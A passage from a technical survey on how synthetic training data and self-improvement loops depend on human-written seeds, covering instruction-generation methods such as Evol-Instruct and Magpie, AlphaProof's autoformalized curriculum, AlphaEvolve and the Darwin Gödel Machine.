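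Generated examples departed from their seeds more easily in subject than in style. Honovich and colleagues trained one T5 model on 64,000 generated examples and another on 64,000 human-written examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on generated data scored slightly lower on the Super-NaturalInstructions test (51.9 against 54.0) but higher on LMentry, a test of basic language skills (42.0 against 34.6). Adding the rephrased instructions raised its LMentry score to 50.7 but lowered its Super-NaturalInstructions score to 49.3. The researchers suspect that the original generated examples had inherited the exact format of the seeds, which helps on a test in the same format and hurts elsewhere.

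The small number of seeds understates the human contribution, because the generator, text-davinci-002, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already instruction-tuned, partly on material from people. When plain GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs instead, the resulting model's score fell only from 48.7 to 44.2. When plain GPT-3 also wrote the outputs, the score fell to 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 kept writing after finishing the answer.

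Self-Instruct got usable outputs from plain GPT-3, probably because its prompts included seed tasks with complete answers and it cut off the generated text where the next task began. Honovich and colleagues asked for outputs without giving any examples. An aligned model, one already trained to respond helpfully to requests, apparently doesn't need the human-written example outputs that Self-Instruct used.

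### Rewriting the seeds to make them harder

Evol-Instruct, the method that *WizardLM* (2023) introduced, starts from a machine-written set. This is the 52,000 instructions behind Alpaca, a Stanford model, which themselves grew from 175 human-written seeds. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT rewrites every instruction using one of six prompts chosen at random. Five of them make it harder:

- add a constraint
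- ask for more depth
- replace general ideas with specific ones
- require more steps of reasoning
- add complicated input, such as code or a table

The sixth asks for a new and rarer task in the same domain. Each rewrite that makes a task harder may add only 10 to 20 words, because a sudden jump to extremely complex instructions would harm the trained model's performance on other tasks.

If the six prompts were equally likely and every rewrite succeeded, about 48% of the instructions would go through all four rounds without becoming a new task. Evol-Instruct therefore changes difficulty more than breadth, and even the sixth prompt, which creates new tasks, stays within the subjects that the original seeds led to.

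ChatGPT also answers each instruction. If a rewrite adds nothing, or if the answer is short and contains "sorry", the loop treats the rewrite as a failure and returns the old version to the pool for another try. This filter limits how hard the tasks can get, since it removes the ones that ChatGPT visibly cannot handle.

Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions. The WizardLM model was trained on 70,000 of them, and the Vicuna model on the same number of conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Human judges preferred WizardLM, whose win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on a new test of 218 instructions and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test. WizardLM lost to ChatGPT overall, by 28.0% to 40.8%, but won on the hardest instructions, by 42.9% to 35.0%.

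*WizardLM* concludes that evolved instructions are better than human ones, but a later comparison in *Magpie* suggests the opposite. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of the newer Llama-3-8B on several public datasets and had a GPT-4 model compare the copies' responses with those of Meta's instruction-tuned version. After an adjustment for length, the copy trained on 112,000 shared user conversations won 27.3% of the time, and the copy trained on 143,000 Evol-Instruct examples won 20.2%. The two studies used different base models, judges and tests, so it is not settled whether evolved instructions are better.

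### Human answers with machine-written questions

Outputs were the weakest part of Self-Instruct's data. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, developed at Meta, that takes outputs from human-written web text instead. The web contains a lot of good explanatory writing, and some of it would be an excellent answer to a question nobody asked, so the method tries to find that question.

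"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" begins with 3,200 pairs of instructions and responses from Open Assistant, a collection that volunteers wrote and ranked. Li and colleagues used only top-ranked English responses. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, to predict the instruction from the response. That copy then wrote an instruction for each of about 502,000 web passages.

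Many of the new pairs were poor, so a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the seeds to write responses to instructions, rated each pair on a five-point scale. Training on the seeds and the best-rated pairs gave a better model, which rated all the pairs again to select the data for the final round. The strictest selection kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

Adding more web pairs kept improving the model when the pairs went through selection, but did not improve it otherwise. The 65-billion-parameter version beat text-davinci-003, another instruction-tuned GPT-3, in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from Open Assistant, won 71.8%. By GPT-4's judgments, the web passages evidently helped more than several thousand extra human demonstrations.

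The 3,200 seeds teach one model what an instruction looks like and another what a good answer looks like. They are only a small part of the human-written material, because people also wrote every passage that serves as an answer.

### No seed instructions at all

Xu and colleagues used no seed tasks. A chat model's input normally contains fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. The researchers gave Llama-3-Instruct only the opening marker, and because the model continues whatever text it receives, it wrote a plausible user request. They then gave the request back to the model in the normal way and recorded its answer. Repeating this with random sampling produced 3 million request-answer pairs from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter model.

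Magpie requires a model that has already been trained on user requests, such as Llama-3-Instruct, which Meta tuned on more than 10 million examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that aligned models implicitly memorise the distribution of instructions in their training data. If so, Magpie recovers some of the variety in Meta's private data, and whatever people contributed to that data is a hidden seed set.

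The Magpie paper also compares Magpie directly with Self-Instruct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 100,000 examples by each method, and a copy of the Llama-3-8B base model was fine-tuned on each set. When their responses were compared with GPT-4 Turbo's, the model trained on Magpie data won 20.2% of the time after adjustment for length, and the model trained on Self-Instruct data won 7.2%. The paper attributes the gap to the seed tasks, because most of the Self-Instruct instructions followed their patterns and lacked diversity.

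This is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison changes the answers as well as the instructions. In Self-Instruct, the model writes answers that imitate the seed examples, and those answers averaged 19 words in the original GPT-3 data. In Magpie, the chat model answers in its usual way, at much greater length. A fairer test of the seeds would have one model answer both sets of instructions in the same way.

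Magpie also reproduces an uneven mixture of subjects. More than half of the larger model's requests are for information, and few require reasoning. A model trained on 300,000 of them scored 47.9% on GSM8K, while Meta's own version scored 71.7%. To compensate, Xu and colleagues chose some subjects themselves, including mathematics and coding, even though Magpie uses no seed tasks. They wrote a short description of an assistant for each subject, placed it before the marker, and generated 150,000 more examples. The GSM8K score rose to 63.1%.

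### What each method still takes from people

| Method | Seeds | Instructions written by | Answers written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks with answers | plain GPT-3 | plain GPT-3 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 15 examples, plus a few for rephrasing | an aligned GPT-3 | an aligned GPT-3 |
| Evol-Instruct | 52,000 instructions grown from 175 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Instruction backtranslation | 3,200 pairs | LLaMA tuned on the seeds | people on the web |
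| Magpie | none | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |

Three of the five methods depend on an aligned teacher, and the teacher's answers can matter as much as the instructions. Li and colleagues compared datasets by fitting w = α log N + C, where w is the win rate and N the number of training examples, so a larger α means that the win rate rises faster as the dataset grows. α was 1.99 for Alpaca's data and 5.40 for Alpaca-GPT4, a version with better responses. When Xu and colleagues kept Magpie's instructions but had a different model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, answer them, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 22.7% to 15.0%. They call the loss slight because the result still beat every rival dataset they had tested with fine-tuning alone, but the loss is about a third of the original win rate.

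The number of seed tasks is a poor measure of human input for these methods. Self-Instruct used 175 seed tasks and Magpie used none, but Magpie started from an instruction-tuned model and Self-Instruct did not.

### The same 175 seeds, used in four ways

Yu and colleagues tested whether recent models still need the original seeds to produce varied queries. They generated 1,000 queries in each condition and measured each set's diversity with the Vendi score.

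In the first group of conditions, four models wrote queries without any seeds. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2-0905 scored lower. By this measure, even the most varied thousand queries were less varied than the 175 human-written seeds, which scored 20.0. The four models also concentrated on noticeably different subjects, which Yu and colleagues attribute to their different pretraining.

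The second group used the seeds in four ways:

- In-context expansion shows the model several seeds as examples, as Self-Instruct does.
- Single-seed evolution rewrites one seed at a time, as Evol-Instruct does.
- Topic prompting gives the model a subject or domain to write about.
- Dataset-as-seed prompting draws on the whole pool as a dataset.

All four methods moved the queries closer to the human seeds, and most made them more varied than the seed-free ones. Using the whole pool as a dataset gave by far the widest coverage, with a score of 29.1. In-context expansion and single-seed evolution stayed close to the diversity of the pool, and topic prompting fell in between.

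The result partly supports Xu and colleagues' complaint that Self-Instruct stays too close to its seeds, since in-context expansion did stay close. But having no seeds was worse for variety in most cases, and drawing on the full range of the pool was much better. How a generator uses its seeds can evidently matter a great deal, even when the seeds stay the same.

The figures 29.1 and 20.0 are not directly comparable, because the first describes 1,000 queries and the second only 175, and a larger set has more room for distinct items. The comparisons among the sets of 1,000 are fairer. The experiment also used a single seed pool, so it does not test whether a more diverse pool would give more diverse tasks. It looked at queries from only one stage of generation, so it does not show whether their diversity would collapse over repeated rounds.

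Above all, the scores measure the diversity of the queries, not the capability of a model trained on them. In instruction backtranslation, training on half a million varied web passages did not help the model until Li and colleagues discarded most of them.

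## Competition problems translated into formal mathematics: AlphaProof

AlphaZero, an earlier program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It didn't need a supply of Go positions, because every game of Go starts from an empty board and self-play can reach the other positions from there. Theorem proving has no common starting point, since each proof starts from a particular statement. A program that has just proved a fact about prime numbers can't get to a question about polynomials by continuing from that proof. It has to be given a new statement, and it needs a wide variety of them to learn many kinds of mathematics.

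AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics, and nearly all the formal statements it trains on derive from problems that people wrote in ordinary language. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*) turned about a million such problems into about 80 million formal statements and trained the prover on them. When a problem was still too hard, they trained the prover further on variants of that problem.

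### Lean and Mathlib

At each point in a Lean proof, the software shows a state, which lists the facts assumed so far and the goals still to prove. The user changes the state with a tactic, a command that carries out one step of reasoning. For example, the goal might be to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" for any statements P and Q. The tactic `intro P Q h` assumes "P and Q" and names the assumption h. The tactic `simp [h]` then simplifies the goal using h, and nothing remains to prove. For AlphaProof, a state is like a position in a board game and a tactic is like a move. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof.

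Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. It holds over 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions, and more than 770 people have contributed to it, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A prover can learn from the library's proofs and use its theorems in new ones. The library also affects which problems people can state in Lean, because they have to define any concept Mathlib lacks before they can state a problem about it.

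### What people supplied

| Material that people wrote or chose | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematical text | about 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text) | pretraining |
| Steps from Mathlib proofs | about 300,000 pairs of a state and the tactic applied to it | learning to write tactics |
| Expert translations into Lean | about 2,500 problems, some 50 with written reasoning | training the translator |
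| Problems in ordinary language | about 1 million | source of about 80 million formal statements |
| Problems already in Lean | about 3,500 | extra starting points |
| Problems paired with a variant | 791 pairs | examples for writing new variants |

The rows overlap. The 3,500 problems already in Lean include the ones experts translated to train the translator. They also include an existing set of practice problems and part of PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Hubert and colleagues also wrote about 100 elementary theorems and some definitions and tactics that Mathlib lacked, many of which Mathlib later adopted.

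The Mathlib pairs contain only about 5 million tokens of tactics, a tiny amount next to the pretraining text, and fine-tuning on them took little compute. But because the pretraining text excluded Lean code, these pairs were the network's main introduction to writing Lean, and they stayed in the training data throughout later training.

### From one million problems to 80 million statements

Autoformalization is machine translation of a problem from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. The team built its translator from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, in four steps.

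1. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems, ranging from pre-algebra to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. For about 50 of them, they also wrote out the reasoning behind the translation.
2. Gemini imitated those 50 examples to write reasoning for the other translations. After simple rules had removed badly formatted output, the team had about 7,000 triplets, each with a problem, some reasoning and a Lean statement.
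3. The fine-tuned translator repeatedly translated problems that already had a correct Lean version. A low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the correct one. The successes joined the training set, which grew to about 70,000 triplets.
4. The translator worked through the million problems, wrote several versions of each, and went back over them as it improved.

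Step 3 is essentially STaR, with a correct Lean statement in place of the stored answer. It produced about 28 triplets for each problem in the experts' original set, so a fairly small amount of skilled work yielded many more examples.

Some problems, such as "find all n for which...", ask for an answer as well as a proof. The Lean statement of such a problem must include a proposed answer, so the team gathered plausible answers along with the questions and inserted them during translation.

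The 80 million statements average about 80 per original problem. Two versions of a problem may differ in how they represent a sequence or where they place a condition, but their proofs will often rest on the same idea. If all versions of a problem counted as identical, the full set's Vendi score could be no higher than one million, even if the original problems were perfectly varied. The true variety could be lower, since Hubert and colleagues do not say which collections the problems came from, and the public collections overlap heavily. However, a faulty translation sometimes produces an interesting new problem.

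A faulty translation can still help train AlphaProof, because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. For example, (a − b) + b = a is true for all integers a and b, but the Lean statement is false if the translator makes them natural numbers. Lean gives every subtraction a value, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, one of the "junk values" that *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists as common traps. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is therefore 3, not 2. AlphaProof can refute the statement with this example and learn from the refutation, which is sound mathematics.

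Errors in the problem set do more harm in loops that check solutions against stored answers. If a stored answer is wrong, the check rejects correct solutions and may reward incorrect ones. Lean checks a proof against the formal statement as written, so a mistranslation can't lead it to accept an invalid proof. However, the prover then practises on a different problem from the intended one, and possibly a trivial one. For instance, if a translation includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them.

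### The main training loop

AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics for a proof state and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The main loop repeats the following steps on many machines at once.

1. A scheduler picks a statement and decides at random, with equal chances, whether the prover should prove it or disprove it.
2. A tree search tries the suggested tactics in Lean, discards the invalid ones and explores the most promising lines further. If a tactic splits a goal into several independent parts, the search has to prove them all.
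3. The search stops when it finds a complete proof or disproof, or when it runs out of budget.
4. The network trains on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs. These make up 90% of its training examples, and the Mathlib pairs make up the other 10%.

As in STaR, failed attempts contribute no training examples. The scheduler limits the time spent on statements that the prover repeatedly fails to settle. In the supplement to their article, Hubert and colleagues give its priority weights:

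| Record of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, tried fewer than eight times, or solved on only some recent attempts | 1 |
| Still unsolved after eight attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

These weights favour statements that the current prover proves on some attempts but not all. People supplied the problems, but the scheduler continually reorders them by difficulty. Earlier work on formal proofs called this statement curriculum learning.

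Hard statements also get longer searches. The search budget starts at 250 simulations, each of which extends the search tree a little. It grows by 17% for every recent failure on the same statement, up to a cap of 16,000. Eight failures would raise it to about 880, and 27 would bring it to the cap.

The share of statements that AlphaProof had proved or disproved rose steadily, until only a fraction remained undecided. Performance on held-out problems also rose, so what the prover learned generalized beyond its training set. Hubert and colleagues describe the result as mastery of the curriculum. It may also mean that statements of useful difficulty were running short by the end, though the researchers did not test whether more such statements would have helped.

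The main loop used about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips. Translating the problems used about 100,000, so expanding the human problem set took more compute than learning from it. These figures don't include the experts' time.

### Training on variants of one problem

When an extensive search fails, AlphaProof can run the training loop again on a single target problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning because the network keeps learning after it receives the problem.

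Gemini, prompted with examples from the 791 pairs, writes variants of the target in Lean. The examples show common ways to approach a hard problem, such as simplifying it, generalizing it, proposing a lemma or looking for an analogy. If the target were an inequality in four variables, one variant might set two of them equal and another might have a weaker bound. A separate program makes small systematic changes to the assumptions and goals. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, become starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds. After removing duplicates and statements with invalid syntax, the team had hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

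A copy of the trained prover then practises on the target and its variants, using the same loop as before. Its search budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles with each failure. Once it proves the target, it stops working on that problem and its variants. (LADDER, a method for training models on integrals, also generates simpler versions of a problem for practice.)

The seed set at this stage is, in a sense, one problem, although the prover has already trained on the whole main curriculum and the model that writes the variants was trained on a great deal of human mathematics. For the benchmark results, the team also pooled the variants of many targets. Practice on one test problem may have helped with another, so the gains don't necessarily come from each target's own variants.

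Hubert and colleagues report that both the quality and the number of machine-written variants of a target problem affect how well test-time training works. Neither the article nor its methods section describes a run of the main loop with fewer human problems or a different mixture of them, so it is unknown how much worse AlphaProof would have been with 100,000 problems than with a million.

### Benchmark results and the 2024 olympiad

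The team tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had translated into Lean by hand. MiniF2F consists mostly of high-school competition problems. The formal-imo set contains 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs. The Putnam test set has 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990, which the team kept out of training.

| Prover and compute per problem | miniF2F (%) | formal-imo (%) | Putnam (%) |
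|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 80.7 | – | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9 | – | 5.3 |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| AlphaProof, test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| AlphaProof, test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The miniF2F scores are not strictly comparable, because AlphaProof used a corrected version of the benchmark. The original included some statements that were false and others with contradictory assumptions. The gap on the Putnam problems is too large for differences of that kind to explain easily.

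Before translation, the team removed source documents that were too similar to the test problems, to keep those problems out of training. The pretraining text may still have included some ordinary-language discussions of past problems. The 2024 IMO was a cleaner test because the team stopped the main training and fixed the system's settings before the problems were released.

Experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each, and the right answer was always among them. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. It then proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training on each. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the contest.

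AlphaGeometry 2, a separate Google DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

### Did AlphaProof do better where translation worked better?

AlphaProof and its translator both did much better in some subjects than in others. Before the contest, Lean experts judged one machine translation of each of 50 past IMO problems. Their verdicts can be compared with the final solve rates on formal-imo.

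| Subject | Translations judged correct (%) | Solved, 12 TPU-hours (%) | Solved, 500 TPU-days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3 | 53.1 | 72.6 |
| Number theory | 76.9 | 61.3 | 75.7 |
| Combinatorics | 33.3 | 13.5 | 20.3 |

This pattern is what one would expect if bad translation left the prover with few sound combinatorics statements to train on. The three subjects with published translation rates also rank in the same order by solve rate on the Putnam problems. Number theory had 72.7% correct translations and a final solve rate of 66.7%, algebra 61.9% and 61.5%, and geometry 54.6% and 35.0%. In a side experiment at the 2024 IMO, the team's translator correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, exactly the three that AlphaProof solved.

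These are small samples, though. The percentages for the 50 IMO problems correspond to 13 of 16 in algebra, 10 of 13 in number theory and 7 of 21 in combinatorics. The ranking of algebra and number theory also reverses between translation and solving, so the IMO table shows only that combinatorics is far behind the other two.

Combinatorics could also be hard both to translate and to prove because its problems often describe an invented game or arrangement, which someone has to define in Lean before anyone can prove anything about it. Human experts failed to translate Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, a combinatorics problem, during the first day. *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes combinatorics as a frequent weakness of both language models and formal provers, and reports 48% on CombiBench, a combinatorics test, compared with 87.9% on PutnamBench. That comparison is rough because CombiBench has serious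 translation errors of its own.

A low success rate for single translations need not cause a shortage of good statements, because the main training set contained many translations of each problem. If each translation had an independent one-in-three chance of being correct, ten attempts would produce at least one correct version 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a translator that fails on a problem once will probably fail on it again. The share of combinatorics problems with at least one good translation was still probably well above a third.

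Test-time training results give some reason to doubt that the supply of statements fully explains AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics. At that stage, the target is already a correct Lean statement, and the prover receives a huge number of related ones. Of the problems still unsolved after the 12-hour search, AlphaProof had solved about 42% in algebra and 37% in number theory by the end of test-time training, but only 8% in combinatorics. More statements near the target evidently didn't remove the difficulty. But the variants may have been worse in combinatorics, and the prover began from a weaker position there, perhaps because of poor training statements earlier. To test the explanation, researchers could add several thousand correct combinatorics statements to the main training set, repeat the run and see whether combinatorics improved more than the other subjects.

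Olympiad geometry shows more clearly how the human-written material limited AlphaProof. Mathlib lacked convenient versions of basic ideas such as incircles and congruence, so many problems were impractical to state. The team left pure geometry out of formal-imo and gave the 2024 geometry problem to AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind reports solved it within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. A machine could therefore solve the problem when it had a suitable language for it. AlphaProof might still have performed poorly on geometry with a better library, but without one it had little chance to train on the subject.

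### Where later provers get their statements

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* solved 580 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, and ByteDance says it used far less computation per problem than AlphaProof's longest runs. The public part of its training data draws on Big-Math and NuminaMath. ByteDance added mathematics textbooks that it had translated itself, including volumes from Graduate Texts in Mathematics.

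*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes an earlier version of the system, which also used public and in-house problems. That version left out problems that the model proved on more than a quarter of its attempts, and a proposer model wrote easier variants of those that were too hard. Seed-Prover 1.5 discarded statements that its starting model had proved more than three times and those it could not prove with any form of prompt. This filter removes false translations, which AlphaProof could learn from by disproving them, and also true statements that are too hard for the starting model.

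Altered versions of existing statements are now used for general training, too. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Cohen and Giunchiglia (2026) generate them from a scarce collection of verified Lean material. The model then writes its own training examples for the altered statements, and Lean does not have to verify every one. Their largest model solves 93.0% of the miniF2F test. Every prover they tested did worse when they altered the miniF2F problems in the same way. Some of the provers may have seen the original problems or close copies, but the changes may also have made the problems harder. Other systems, such as the Self-play Theorem Prover, go further and write new conjectures of their own.

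In *NanoProof*, a much smaller project, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a prover of AlphaProof's type on 96,967 machine-translated statements from a public collection, after fine-tuning it on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test, while AlphaProof solved 96.3% with its shortest search. NanoProof used roughly 800 times fewer statements than AlphaProof, but also over 10,000 times less computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to having fewer statements. Kripner and Straka report that Goedel-Prover-V2, which starts from a large pretrained language model, reaches 88.1%.

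Several strong provers also rely on reasoning in ordinary language. Ju and colleagues describe Harmonic's Aristotle as combining proof search with an informal reasoning pipeline, and credit it with a gold-medal performance at the 2025 IMO. In Seed-Prover 1.5, one model writes a proof in ordinary language, another turns it into a series of Lean lemmas, and a third proves the lemmas. The models that plan these proofs have learned from ordinary mathematical writing as well as from Lean statements. When ByteDance tested the prover on the 2025 IMO, a separate system called Seed-Geometry solved the geometry problem.

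Translation errors matter more when the goal is to solve a particular problem. ByteDance tried its prover on lists of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and reported solving 15, which it judged relatively simple. In other cases, the prover had proved only a trivial or simplified version because the Lean statement did not match the original problem. AlphaProof could train on such statements, but proving them would not solve the original problems.

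## Tasks and starting programs in code-evolving and agent loops

AlphaProof trained on millions of statements, but AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, usually works on one problem or a family of closely related ones. The user supplies a starting program. A language model repeatedly rewrites it, and a scoring function determines which versions to build on. This is a self-improvement loop only in a loose sense, because the code improves but the language model's parameters never change.

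### What an AlphaEvolve user supplies

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how people work with AlphaEvolve, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on using it to speed up a form of encryption, describe similar inputs:

- a statement of the problem in ordinary language, which goes into the language model's prompt
- a starting program, typically a naive solution that nobody has optimized
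- an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and gives it a score
- expert advice or background, such as a known result or an idea from a paper

AlphaEvolve can also run without the advice. It can rewrite a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, while its predecessor, FunSearch, changed a single function of up to 10 to 20 lines. The user therefore has to decide less of the program's design in advance.

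*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of search with a graph problem, in which the goal is to draw as many edges as possible among 50 points without creating a triangle or a loop of four edges. Suppose the starting program adds random edges and keeps the ones that break neither rule. One candidate then goes through a round like this.

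1. AlphaEvolve picks one of the better-scoring programs in its database, here the starting program, and puts it in a prompt with the problem statement and any advice.
2. The language model writes a changed version. For example, the new program might remove two edges whenever it gets stuck and then try to add three.
3. The evaluator runs the new program for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, starting from the best graph that any program has found so far.
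4. The program's score is the number of edges in the best graph it reaches, minus a penalty for triangles and four-edge loops.
5. If the score ranks high enough, the program joins the database and can become the parent of later versions.

The best possible answer is the Hoffman-Singleton graph, which has 175 edges. The evolved programs search for such a graph instead of outputting one directly, so one slow call to the language model can start a low-compute search through millions of graphs.

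### How much the user's choices matter

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on several. People usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem, but the choices they made in preparing it had large effects.

Asking for programs that search, as in the example above, gave much better results than asking for programs that construct the answer directly. The form of the score also mattered. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for moving two cylinders closer together, so the team used a score based on distances, which made the search faster and more successful.

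In geometry, running many versions of a problem together, with different numbers of points and dimensions, worked better than running one alone, because a method that suits one version is often a good start for the others. But when Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for every size n, AlphaEvolve did better if it saw earlier solutions only for small n. They think that having less data encouraged more fundamental ideas.

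Their clearest example of a hint concerns Nikodym sets. In a finite plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime p, a Nikodym set is a collection of points such that every point x in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The whole plane qualifies, so the challenge is to leave out as many points as possible. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points, but without hints AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. For p = 101, the plane has about 104 million points, and the two amounts are roughly 1,030,000 and 94,000, ignoring constant factors.

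The team then reran the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that the better size was possible, but not how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known result with several different constructions.

The hint may have kept the search from stopping at a weaker construction. It may also have helped the language model recall a published one. Recall is plausible because, on a related problem in four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's answer matched a published construction almost everywhere, although nobody had given it the paper. Either way, people can give this kind of hint only when they know, or strongly suspect, how good the best answer is.

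Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem, and that insightful advice almost always led to significantly better results. They also got better at prompting it with practice. These are the team's impressions from many runs, and they did not measure how experts compared with non-experts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* partly supports these impressions. It describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

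The effect of the starting program is less clear. The ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a system at a time) varied the amount of parallel computation and the choice of language model, but not the starting program. Its influence may fade quickly in this kind of search, because each new program begins from the best construction found so far. A clever starting program could still steer the language model toward one approach and away from better ones.

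### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves a program that solves the user's problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies a similar search to a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read, write and run code. The agent edits its own software while the language model stays frozen. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on programming tasks instead of requiring a proof.

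The team deliberately made the starting agent simple. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. Its prompt gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and how to run the tests. The loop then runs for 80 iterations, producing one new agent in each.

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and having many working offspring lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
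2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test results, propose a new feature and add it to its own code.
3. Test the resulting agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

An agent can therefore score badly and still stay in the archive. The benchmark tasks mainly affect which agents are chosen to produce new ones, and logs from the tasks also help determine what to change. In the main run, the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from which people had removed unsolvable ones. Each new agent attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140. A second run used up to 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

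The evolved agents could view files by line and replace individual pieces of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues compared the best agent from each run with the starting agent, including on tasks and models not used in that run.

| Tasks used in evolution | Test | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
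| Polyglot | full Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |

The score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the evolutionary search, compared with 16.5 points on the full benchmark. When many agents are compared on only 50 tasks, the top score is partly due to luck.

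The choice of tasks also affected how well the improvements transferred. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, but the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. One possible reason is that SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files in a large project, while most Polyglot tasks require writing a solution from scratch in one file. But agents in the SWE-bench run were also tested on more tasks, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than o3-mini, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference.

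Zhang and colleagues also evolved an agent using only the Python tasks from Polyglot. It was slightly better at Python than the agent evolved on all the languages, but worse at the other languages. It still did far better than the starting agent on languages that weren't used during its evolution.

Two ablations of the search procedure did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to the agent did not lead to better modifications, and progress tapered off quickly. In the other, the loop kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and one bad change made later progress harder. Neither ablation changed the starting agent, so it is unclear whether a more elaborate one would have led to a better result or only a faster start.

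Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that do better on the benchmark are also better at modifying themselves. This is reasonable for a programming benchmark, since self-modification is a programming task, but the same reasoning would not apply to a benchmark in another field. They suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agent, which would make the method less dependent on a fixed set. Later systems have changed other parts of the method. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

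### Example tasks for real software

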